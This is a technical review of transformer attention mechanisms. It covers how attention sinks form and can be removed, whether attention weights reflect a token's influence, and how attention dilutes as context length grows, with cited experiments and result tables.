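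ReLU attention is a counterexample that shows why the first premise matters. It replaces negative scores with zero and, in Ran-Milo's version, divides the results by the number of tokens after BOS. A head can solve the task perfectly with no attention to BOS by giving the trigger's query a score of 1 with each of those tokens, which produces the exact average, and giving every other query a score of 0. In experiments on sequences of 16 tokens, softmax models put nearly all their weight on BOS wherever they had to output zero, while ReLU models put almost none there.

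The proof covers any attention function whose total weight always stays above some fixed positive amount, even if the weights don't sum to one, provided that extra tokens never increase the weight of existing ones. Lowering the total from one to a half would therefore not prevent sinks. To avoid them, a head has to be able to bring its total weight close to zero.

### From the proof to language models

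Real heads sometimes behave as the task requires. Ran-Milo cites the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B and a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

Other premises hold only approximately. For example, a language model rarely needs an output of exactly zero. Fesser and colleagues varied this requirement in small models and found that sinks also formed when the model only had to shrink its output for some tokens. The closer the target was to zero, the stronger the sink became. Sinks also formed when few tokens required no output, though they took longer to form during training.

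A model can learn to mark the first token even when it has no label, because it is the only token that can't attend to anything before it. The requirement of a marked first token, which looks like a more serious restriction, can therefore be met in the models that Gu and colleagues tested, which had sinks even though the test sequences contained no BOS token.

The largest gap is that Ran-Milo's theorems cover only attention layers, without feed-forward networks or a residual stream. In a complete model, a later component could cancel a head's unwanted output. A head could also attend to its own token and write a harmless update, as in the diagonal attention that Súkeník and colleagues described. The multi-layer theorem guarantees only one sink, in one layer, at one position, so it can't explain why nearly four in five heads of Llama 3.1 405B are strong sinks.

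The result is conditional. If a softmax head has to output almost nothing at most tokens and pass on content at a few, a sink follows from the architecture, and changing the optimiser or the random seed will not remove it. Whether a head learns to behave this way depends on training. This fits the comparison of objectives, where models that only had to answer a final question gained little from keeping head outputs near zero elsewhere.

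### How trained models build a sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model to three interacting parts. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query in a head. Each token $j$ therefore gets a contribution to its score,

$$\Delta_j = \frac{b_Q \cdot W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $x_j$ is the token's residual stream and $W_K$ the key matrix. This contribution is the same for every query, and in most deep layers it is by far the largest for the first token.

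GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's initial vector. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with extremely large values, known as massive activations, in three of its coordinates. The query bias and the key matrix respond most strongly to the same three coordinates, which gives the first token its high attention score.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account by altering the trained model while it processed 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each piece gave to the first position.

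| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1 |
| Give position 1 the vector for position 2 | 1.7 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 55.7 |
| Erase the identity of the first token | 56.1 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 28.3 |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9 |
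| Disable the three coordinates in the key matrix | 36.7 |
| Disable three random coordinates instead | 56.3 |

The sink depends on the processed position signal and very little on which token comes first. The query bias and the three coordinates explain only part of the sink, since a considerable one remains without them.

GPT-2's sink depends on these parts, but other transformers can have sinks without them. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that many models with sinks have no query bias, and that other researchers found sinks in transformers without feed-forward networks or without position information. Removing the position vectors from the trained GPT-2 nearly destroyed its sink, but a model that Gu and colleagues trained without position information still developed one. Training can evidently produce sinks with different parts. Ran-Milo and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks meet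 a computational need, though their experiments test how the sink works, not what it is for.

Llama 2 7B has neither learned position vectors nor, in its standard design, a query bias. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the model's sink to the causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, so a head returns that token's value unchanged. Every later token receives a weighted average of several values. Averaging reduces variance. For example, the mean of 100 independent values has a hundredth of the variance of one. The output at the first position therefore differs more from the typical output than later outputs do.

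In an early layer, this difference activates a feed-forward neuron with unusually large weights. The neuron writes most of its output into a few coordinates of the residual stream. After the normalisation step before the next attention layer, the largest coordinate of the first token's vector is about 260 times the average coordinate size. The token's key then points in a nearly fixed direction, and many heads produce queries that match it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which normalisation turns all vectors with massive activations into nearly the same vector, so their keys barely change from one prompt to the next.

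Li and colleagues created sinks at other positions. When they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, it became a sink. It also became a sink when they moved its attention output further from the average output. Making the output longer without changing its direction did not create a sink. Both ways of creating a sink also worked in Llama 3 8B.

Their account also explains why, as Gu and colleagues found, the first-token sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models when a text consists of one repeated token. Averaging identical values leaves them unchanged, so every position looks like a first position and attention spreads over all of them.

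In this account, the causal mask sets the first token apart even in an untrained model, but only training produces the neuron that amplifies this difference into a sink.

Li and colleagues then trained models with 152 million parameters in which they rescaled the output of every head to a standard size. The sinks largely disappeared, although the weights still came from softmax and summed to one. This is probably because a sink can no longer turn a head off when rescaling enlarges even a tiny output. Prediction also improved, with the average loss over four runs falling from 2.78 to 2.74. The sum-to-one rule alone is therefore not enough to produce sinks, which must also be useful to the head.

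### Other ways for a head to do nothing

If a sink serves as an off switch, a model with a better switch should stop using it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows how close the comparison is. When the first token's value is almost zero, a head's output is

$$o_i \;\approx\; (1-\alpha_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{i1}}\, v_j .$$

The sum is what the head would output if the first token were excluded, and the factor in front shrinks it. If the sink receives 95 per cent of the weight, the output is a twentieth of the sum.

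Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave each head an explicit control of this kind. Their gate computes a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of a head's output, based on the current token's residual stream, and multiplies the entry by it:

$$\tilde o_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot o_i .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The head can now write nothing to the residual stream, whatever its attention weights are. The researchers compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. In the table, the activation column gives the largest values in the residual stream, averaged over layers, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

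| Gate | Attention to first token (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.03 | 58.8 |
| On each head's output | 4.8 | 94 | 5.76 | 60.8 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.80 | 60.1 |
| On the values | 29.7 | 125 | 5.82 | 59.2 |
| On the output, same for every input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.92 | 59.0 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.90 | 60.1 |

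The gate in the last row can halve an output but can't switch it off, and the sink stays almost as strong as before. A gate on the values also leaves much of the sink in place, because it acts on a token before any query attends to it and so can't switch off a head for just one query. The model with this gate has far smaller massive activations than the ungated model, yet the first token still gets 29.7 per cent of the attention. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations, though they may usually form that way.

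Adding the gate improved the model more than adding extra heads with a similar number of parameters. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gains were smaller, with perplexity falling from 6.18 to 6.13 and the MMLU score rising from 59.1 to 59.6. Training also became more stable. At one high learning rate, the ordinary model failed to train, while the gated one reached its best result.

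On RULER, a long-text benchmark, the gated model and the ordinary one scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, the length of the longest texts in their training. After the researchers adjusted RoPE to extend both models to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the adjustment, but they offer no proof.

Removing the sink can't be the whole reason for the better results, because the gate that never falls below 0.5 kept the sink and still achieved almost half of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute functions that two matrices in a row can't. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) report in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that, in a gated model with about 1 billion parameters, the gate weakened patterns associated with sink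 tokens considerably more than others. They also note that Qwen3-Next uses this gate in production.

A second approach changes softmax itself. Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The extra key became a sink in 73.3 per cent of heads, the rate at the first token fell to zero, and the prediction loss hardly changed. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value vector instead, the sink returned to the first token. Sinks evidently tend to form where attention weight has no effect on the head's output.

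OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a simpler version. As OpenAI's *gpt oss* explains, each head has a learned number in the denominator of softmax, which lets it pay no attention to any token. With this number written as $b$, the weights become

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} .$$

If a head gives 20 tokens a score of −4 each, ordinary softmax assigns each token 5 per cent of the attention. With the extra term and $b$ set to 0, all 20 together receive about 27 per cent, and the rest is assigned to no token. If one of the tokens scores 6 instead, the 20 together receive more than 99 per cent. Fixing $b$ at 0 adds one to the denominator, and Su and colleagues report that this change reduced attention to the first token from 65 to 3.3 per cent.

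The effect on quality seems to be small. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained models of four sizes with and without the learned term. It lowered the loss by 0.019 in models with 10 million parameters and by 0.005 in models with 124 million. At 350 million the reduction was 0.010, but with a standard error of 0.008. Wang then added a gate that shrinks a token's value according to the value itself. This lowered the loss little or no further at the smallest size and by about another 0.009 at the largest. Wang attributes this to the gate filtering irrelevant information out of the values, a benefit separate from letting a head do nothing. If so, the gain from gating would combine both benefits, in proportions that change with model size.

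More radical replacements for softmax have performed worse. Softpick, which sets low scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, had a sink rate of zero in models with 340 million parameters. But according to *Underscoring the Problem* (2026), it falls behind softmax as models grow, and its inventors attribute this to heads that stop working during training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, sigmoid attention learned more slowly than softmax and ended with a higher loss.

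A working alternative doesn't always replace the first token as the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes tests of the gpt-oss term in a model with 10 billion parameters that attends only to selected blocks of text. In some heads the new term absorbed most of the spare attention, while in others the first token remained the sink. It isn't clear why Gu and colleagues saw a clean shift with their extra key when these tests did not. The term didn't consistently improve perplexity, and the developers left it out of their final design. They had also stopped forcing the model to select the first block, but it learned to select that block in every layer and head.

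## Whether a high attention weight means a large influence

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The first token adds a vector of length 0.08 to the head's output. The second adds one of length 1.0, which is more than twelve times as long even though the token has a quarter of the weight.

The first token can still have a large influence, depending on how we remove it. If we set its value to zero and keep the weights, the output changes by only 0.08. But if we block attention to it, softmax gives all the weight to the second token, which then adds a vector of length 5 instead of 1. In general, if $o_i'$ is the head's output after we block token $j$, the change is

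$$o_i' - o_i = \alpha_{ij}\,(o_i' - v_j),$$

while setting the token's value to zero changes the output by $-\alpha_{ij} v_j$. Blocking a token with a high weight has a large effect unless its value resembles what the head would output without it. Zeroing the value has a large effect only if the value is long enough. Researchers have used both kinds of removal, and the results can differ sharply.

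### The dispute of 2019

In the 2010s, researchers often presented a heat map of attention weights as the reason for a model's prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running state at each step. Their main model used a single attention layer to average these states into one vector and made its prediction from that vector. The tasks included classifying film reviews, answering questions about news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital records.

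Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word, and how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with sensitivity and 0.3 with deletion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the task was to distinguish baseball posts from hockey posts, the correlations were only about 0.1. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity on film reviews was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the correlations were lower in the recurrent model because its state at one word can carry information from all the others.

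They then changed the weights and left the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but the researchers constructed other weights that emphasised "was" and led to the same prediction. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible. However, changing the weights considerably changed the predictions for hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in such a record determine the diagnosis.

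In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the model's decision changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. They found the results tentatively encouraging for attention, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision. This surprised them, because the models typically divided their attention among ten sentences or fewer.

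In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with swapped weights, because no trained model had produced the new weights. Training had fitted the attention layer and the rest of the model to each other, while Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each text.

Such weights are also easy to find because a classifier with two possible answers reduces the weighted average to a single number. To leave the prediction unchanged, new weights need only sum to one and give the same final number. The average film review in the data had 179 tokens, each with its own weight, so the weights could change in 177 independent directions. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the existence of other weights doesn't make the original ones meaningless, because a prediction can have more than one explanation.

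Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. To see whether a task needs attention, they trained models with equal attention weights on every word. On one news task, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so performance on that task is weak evidence about attention. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights usually couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's results had suggested.

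Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that saw every word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than equal weights in all four tasks, so they contained some information about which words matter. The imitator's weights did much worse than the original weights on three tasks and just as well on the fourth, anaemia.

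Part of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention weights can still provide plausible explanations, but warn against treating them as the only faithful explanation.

None of these experiments used a transformer. The models had one or two layers of attention between the text and the answer, whereas a current language model has dozens of layers and often more than a thousand heads. The concern about mixed states still applies to transformers, because the residual stream at one token also contains information from others. Attention weights may be harder to swap without changing the output, since a language model has to produce probabilities for a whole vocabulary instead of a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the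 most open-ended of Jain and Wallace's tasks, answering questions about news articles, was also hard to manipulate by shuffling.

### Adding the length and direction of values

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the length of each value vector in a transformer after multiplying it by its attention weight. This gives 0.08 and 1.0 for the two tokens in the opening example. The measure can't detect cancellation between tokens. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 and values of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each gets a score of 1.5 even though the output is zero.

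Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights also take direction into account, because they multiply the attention weight by the relative length of the value and its cosine with the output. In a layer with several heads, the researchers compare each value with the combined output of all the heads, so the contributions sum to one across all tokens and heads. A head that adds almost nothing to the output therefore has a small total contribution, even if it attends sharply to one token. Attention weights don't show this difference between heads, because they sum to one in every head.

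In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weight alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in the contributions of tokens after the first, but only 8 per cent for the first token. For the later tokens, multiplying the weight by the relative length of the value raised the figure to 58 per cent, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83 per cent. The weight is therefore a moderately good guide to what a later token adds, and accounting for direction improves it more than accounting for length does.

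Cunningham and Muça Cirone then tested which measure best identifies the tokens that a model's predictions depend on. They used Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with texts of up to 512 tokens. In each head, they scored a token by averaging a measure over all the positions that could attend to it. They set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much the model's perplexity rose. In a second test, they did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens. With a good measure, perplexity should rise a lot in the first test and little in the second.

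On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best for every model and every share of tokens removed, and raw attention weights did worst. Including the length of the value vectors helped, and including their direction helped most. The ranking was largely the same on educational web text, although it differed for DeepSeek-7B when the researchers removed the highest-scoring tokens. On multiple-choice and other questions, Llama 3.1 8B also kept its normal accuracy at higher removal rates when the researchers used contribution weights to choose which tokens to remove.

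Zeroing a single value vector changes a head's output by exactly the weighted length that Kobayashi and colleagues measure. The advantage of also including direction therefore suggests that the model is more sensitive to changes along the layer's output than to changes of the same size in other directions. But the scores are averages over many queries, so the test doesn't show how well a weight reflects a token's importance to one particular query.

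### Whether sinks are inert

The main test excluded attention sinks, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone identified by how closely each token's vector aligned with the BOS token's. When they allowed sinks to be removed, zeroing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. The test counts more damage as evidence of a better measure, so by that rule raw attention weights succeeded. The researchers consider this a failure because sinks carry no meaning but get higher weights than words that do. Raw weights therefore do worst only when sinks are excluded.

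Contribution weights can instead understate a token's importance, because a sink can add little to each output and still be necessary. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures gave some of them low scores, so removing the low-scoring tokens damaged this model early.

Many accounts describe sinks as no-ops because their values are close to zero, so a head that attends to them writes almost nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that these small values also point in a consistent direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value has an average cosine of about −0.2 with the values of other tokens, which have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. If a head gives small weights to many tokens, their values add up along a shared direction, and the sink's value cancels part of the sum.

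They tested this by shrinking the first token's value in layers 2 to 30 while Llama processed 128 passages of web text. If the sink were inert, this should have made little difference, but perplexity rose steadily as the value approached zero. This is good evidence that the sink isn't inert in this model. The evidence that it acts as a brake is weaker, because a BOS token at the start of a text has the same value every time, and the later layers may have come to rely on it as a constant, whatever its direction.

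The researchers also found that a head's output was often shortest when the sink had less than all of the weight. Suppose the weighted average of the other tokens' values has length 1, and the sink's value has length 0.3 and a cosine of −0.2 with that average. The output is shortest when the sink has about 88 per cent of the weight. Its length is then 0.27, compared with 0.30 when the sink has all of the weight. The opposing direction strengthens this effect, but the output would still be shortest at about 92 per cent if the two vectors were perpendicular.

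In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token (the attention sink) received 71 per cent of the attention but made only 14 per cent of the contribution to the output, averaged over layers and positions. The average contribution is positive even though the sink's value points away from the other tokens' values, because when a head gives most of its weight to the sink, the sink's value largely determines the direction of the output.

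Other models can work without such a brake. Gu and colleagues trained small models with an extra key whose value was zero, and those models learned to use an inert sink, which Llama 3.1 8B did not.

### Redirecting attention

If weight determines influence, giving a token more weight should change what the model does. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They used articles, prepositions and punctuation marks because they suspected that these tokens help a model carry information across a clause. They added a fixed amount to the attention scores of all these tokens in every head and layer of four language models with up to 3 billion parameters.

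At the strongest setting, the mean weight on these tokens, measured five positions back, rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. These increases of 16 and 24 per cent are relative to the tokens' original weight, which means that far less than 16 per cent of all attention moved. It isn't clear why the increase was so small. The setting added 2 to each boosted token's score, which multiplies its weight relative to an unboosted token's by 7.4. In a single head, that would produce an increase of 16 to 24 per cent only if the boosted tokens already had about four fifths of the weight.

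Redirecting the attention did not significantly improve the performance of GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones, for a net effect close to zero. Llama 3.2 3B did worse by up to 5 percentage points, but this result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their residual streams, and that the attention they receive is mostly a by-product.

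The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The researchers confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but tested its effects at up to 90. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which their formula defines as the loss of attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly the results measure the model's predictions.

A separate experiment tested whether models that lose more attention with distance are worse at recalling facts. Each model read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 per cent of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5 per cent. Average attention had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT and by 90 per cent in Llama, so the model that lost less attention recalled more. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless take this comparison as evidence that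 the loss of attention doesn't predict recall. The results within each model support their claim better, since both models recalled more at 80 tokens than at 10 even though attention had fallen. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

Changing attention in selected heads can have a clear effect. In the "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice experiments, the model's answer changed when researchers altered what particular heads responded to. Giving a whole class of tokens more weight in every head is much less targeted, because many heads may have nothing useful to read from those tokens.

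In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, a model that turns random noise into an image over many steps. Its image tokens and prompt tokens attend to each other. At each step, Wu and Summa blocked the token that received the most attention in each head of a middle layer. These tokens had received about 9.5 per cent of the attention on average.

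Across 553 prompts, blocking them had no detectable effect on an automatic measure of how well the images matched the prompt. Scores from a model trained to predict human preferences also stayed about the same. But the images themselves changed. In a comparison that blocked the same token in every head, blocking the most-attended token changed the image about six times as much as blocking a random one. When the researchers blocked ten or more of the most-attended tokens, the preference score fell more than it did with random tokens, while the prompt-match score remained stable.

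The most-attended tokens therefore strongly influenced which image the model produced, but not whether it fitted the prompt. Nearly all of these tokens belonged to the prompt, but Wu and Summa didn't determine whether they were meaningful words or padding, so some may not have been sinks in the sense used for language models. The prompt could also have influenced the image through layers that Wu and Summa didn't alter. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) similarly reports that skipping the heads with sinks in a video generator had little effect.

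### From one layer to the answer

Even an exact measure of what a token adds to one layer doesn't show how much the token influences the answer, because later layers can amplify, cancel or leave unused that contribution. Blocking attention from the final position to a token doesn't remove all of the token's influence either, since its information can still reach the final position through other positions. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses such blocking to find which steps in a model's written reasoning a later step depends on. This only approximates removing a step, which would also change the keys and values of every step after it.

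A model can also contain two components that do the same work. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that removing either one may have little effect, while removing both has a large effect. Tests that remove one component at a time would then make both look unimportant. The same problem arises when other heads compensate for the one removed.

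A similar gap appears in models that use attention weights to combine the outputs of earlier layers. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines one such design. At the final token, the feed-forward networks put 60 per cent of their weight on the output of the current block of layers and less than half as much on the initial token vectors. Yet removing the initial vectors lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the current block's output.

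In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) try to measure a token's influence by tracing credit for an answer backwards through all the layers. At each head, they divide the credit among the tokens according to how far their attention-weighted value vectors point in the relevant direction. They then pass the credit on to the earlier components that shaped the head's queries, keys and values. A token can therefore get credit for causing a head to attend somewhere, even if the head copies nothing from it.

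They applied this to GPT-2 small with short texts that mention two people, such as Alice and Bob, and break off as Bob is handing someone a drink. The model should continue with "Alice". For the wrong answer, "Bob", the first mention of Bob received 22.2 per cent of the positive credit and the second received 7.3 per cent. The second mention triggers heads that suppress the repeated name, which offsets much of the support it would otherwise give to "Bob".

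Credit in this sense still doesn't show that a component is necessary for the task. Components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt, including matching control prompts in which no name was repeated. Components that earlier experiments had shown to be necessary received much less credit on the control prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first-layer components act like a constant that the model adds to every prediction. They could identify this pattern only because they had control prompts, and some tasks have no suitable control.

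## What happens to attention as the context grows

Adding one strongly matching token can greatly reduce the weight on a relevant token, as in the three-key example. In a long text, many weak matches can have the same effect. Every extra token adds a positive amount to the softmax denominator, so the weight on a relevant token falls unless its score rises. This effect, called attention dilution or dispersion, is a popular explanation for why language models often do worse on long texts than on short ones, but it fits some failures much better than others.

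### The lead a token needs

Suppose one relevant token scores $\Delta$ higher than each of the $n-1$ other tokens, which all have the same score. Subtracting that shared score from every token leaves the weights unchanged. The relevant token then adds $e^{\Delta}$ to the denominator and each of the others adds 1, so its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}.$$

To hold half of the attention, the token needs $e^{\Delta} = n-1$, which means a lead of $\ln(n-1)$.

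| Tokens in the context | Weight with a lead of 5 (%) | Weight with a lead of 10 (%) | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.9 | 95.7 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 68.8 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 18.1 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.015 | 2.2 | 13.8 |

If a token's lead stays fixed, its weight eventually falls almost in inverse proportion to the length of the text. But the lead needed to prevent this grows slowly, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. A head that works at 1,000 tokens needs only twice the lead to work equally well at a million.

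In real text, the other tokens don't all have the same score. A token that scores 10 above the ordinary ones adds as much to the softmax denominator as about 22,000 of them. One token that scores close to the relevant one can therefore reduce the relevant token's weight as much as a whole chapter of unrelated text.

### Why softmax can't stay sharp forever

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a trained transformer can't keep increasing the lead indefinitely. If all of a head's scores lie between two fixed numbers that are $\delta$ apart, every weight satisfies

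$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \;\le\; \alpha_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

A token's attention weight is largest when that token has the highest possible score and all the others have the lowest. This upper limit shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens $n$ grows, whatever the head has learned.

The rest of the proof shows that such fixed limits exist. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set. Attention averages vectors, and an average can't lie outside the range of the vectors it averages. A continuous feed-forward network turns a bounded range into another bounded range. The queries and keys therefore stay bounded through any fixed number of layers, as do their dot products. For any weight above zero, there is a text length beyond which no token in any head reaches that weight.

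The theorem assumes that every head attends to the whole text and that the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the scores, stays above a fixed positive value. It doesn't apply to sliding-window heads, where the number of tokens sharing the attention stops growing, or to attention functions such as the plain sigmoid, whose weights don't have to sum to one.

How soon the limit matters depends heavily on $\delta$, the gap between the highest and lowest score. Veličković and colleagues ran two Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The gap averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, but the largest gaps were 14.78 and 32.74. In a text of 4,000 tokens, a gap of 5.7 limits any single token to about 7 per cent of the weight. With a gap of 32.74, one token could in principle hold half the weight until the text reached about 165 trillion tokens. So the theorem has no practical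 consequence for the sharpest heads at the lengths models use.

The effect of context length on attention matters more when a model has to handle far more items than it saw in training. Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent with 16 items, 53.8 per cent with 1,024 and 12.4 per cent with 16,384.

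Training on longer texts can help keep attention concentrated, because it encourages larger gaps between the scores of relevant tokens and those of other tokens. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), models trained on longer sequences concentrated their attention more at every length tested. A language model also has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and only a few of them need to stay concentrated for it to retrieve a fact. Even a small weight can be enough if the relevant token has a long value vector or the other tokens' values largely cancel out.

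### Measuring how far attention spreads

Researchers usually measure the spread of attention by its entropy,

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H$ of a head's attention weights, measured in nats (using the natural logarithm), is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. So $e^{H}$ is roughly the number of tokens a head divides its attention among.

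In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of about 8,000 tokens and then tested them on longer ones. In their model with full softmax attention, the average entropy of the attention weights rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. Attention spread evenly over about 85 tokens would have the first entropy, and over about 1,200 tokens the second. That is a fourteenfold increase, for a text only eight times as long. Entropy can grow this fast when weight moves from a few favoured tokens to the many others.

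Over the same range, the model's success rate at retrieving a single hidden fact fell from 100 per cent at 8,000 tokens to 75 per cent at 32,000 and 1 per cent at 64,000.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) points out that low entropy shows that attention is concentrated, but not whether the attended positions are relevant. For example, a head that gives all its weight to a sink has an entropy of zero. Averaging entropy across heads also hides differences between them. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found some heads whose entropy stayed close to zero for every query and others whose entropy changed with the query.

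*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) measured attention on 100 long documents in a collection of models that differed in architectural details. Higher attention entropy and stronger sinks were associated with better long-context performance. A rise in entropy within one model as its input grows is therefore better evidence of dilution than a difference in entropy between two models.

### Sharpening the scores

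If longer texts require larger leads, one remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) proposes the factor $s \ln n$, where $s$ is a number the model can learn. A token with an original lead of $\Delta$ then has the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{n^{s\Delta}}{n^{s\Delta} + n - 1}.$$

If $s\Delta$ is greater than 1, the relevant token's weight approaches 1 as the context grows. If $s\Delta$ is less than 1, the weight still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly.

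If we choose $s$ so that the factor is 1 at 1,000 tokens, it is 1.67 at 100,000 tokens. Over that range, a token with a clear lead of 8 rises from 75 per cent of the weight to 86 per cent with scaling, but falls to 3 per cent without it. A token with a weaker lead of 5 still loses weight with scaling, but it falls from 13 per cent to 4 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

Hu and colleagues tried a related correction on their model without retraining it. They left queries in the first 8,192 positions unchanged and gradually lengthened later ones, by about 21 per cent at 64,000 tokens. This halved the increase in entropy. Accuracy at finding the single hidden fact rose from 1 to 100 per cent at 64,000 tokens and from 0 to 98 per cent at 128,000. On a harder test with several similar facts, it rose from 0 to 83 per cent at 64,000 tokens. Since the change did little except sharpen attention, this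 is strong evidence that dilution caused much of the original failure. Even with the correction, accuracy at following a chain of variable assignments was only 21 per cent at 64,000 tokens, compared with 54 per cent at 8,000.

Sharpening attention too much is also harmful. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified attention layer in which every token has a similarity of 1 with itself and the same lower similarity $\rho$ with every other token. They multiply the scores by $\gamma \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and let $n$ grow. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, each token attends almost evenly to all the others, and without a residual stream their vectors all converge to the same direction. If $\gamma$ is above that value, each token attends only to itself and the layer moves no information between tokens.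 Attention is useful only near the boundary, so the scaling factor has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$.

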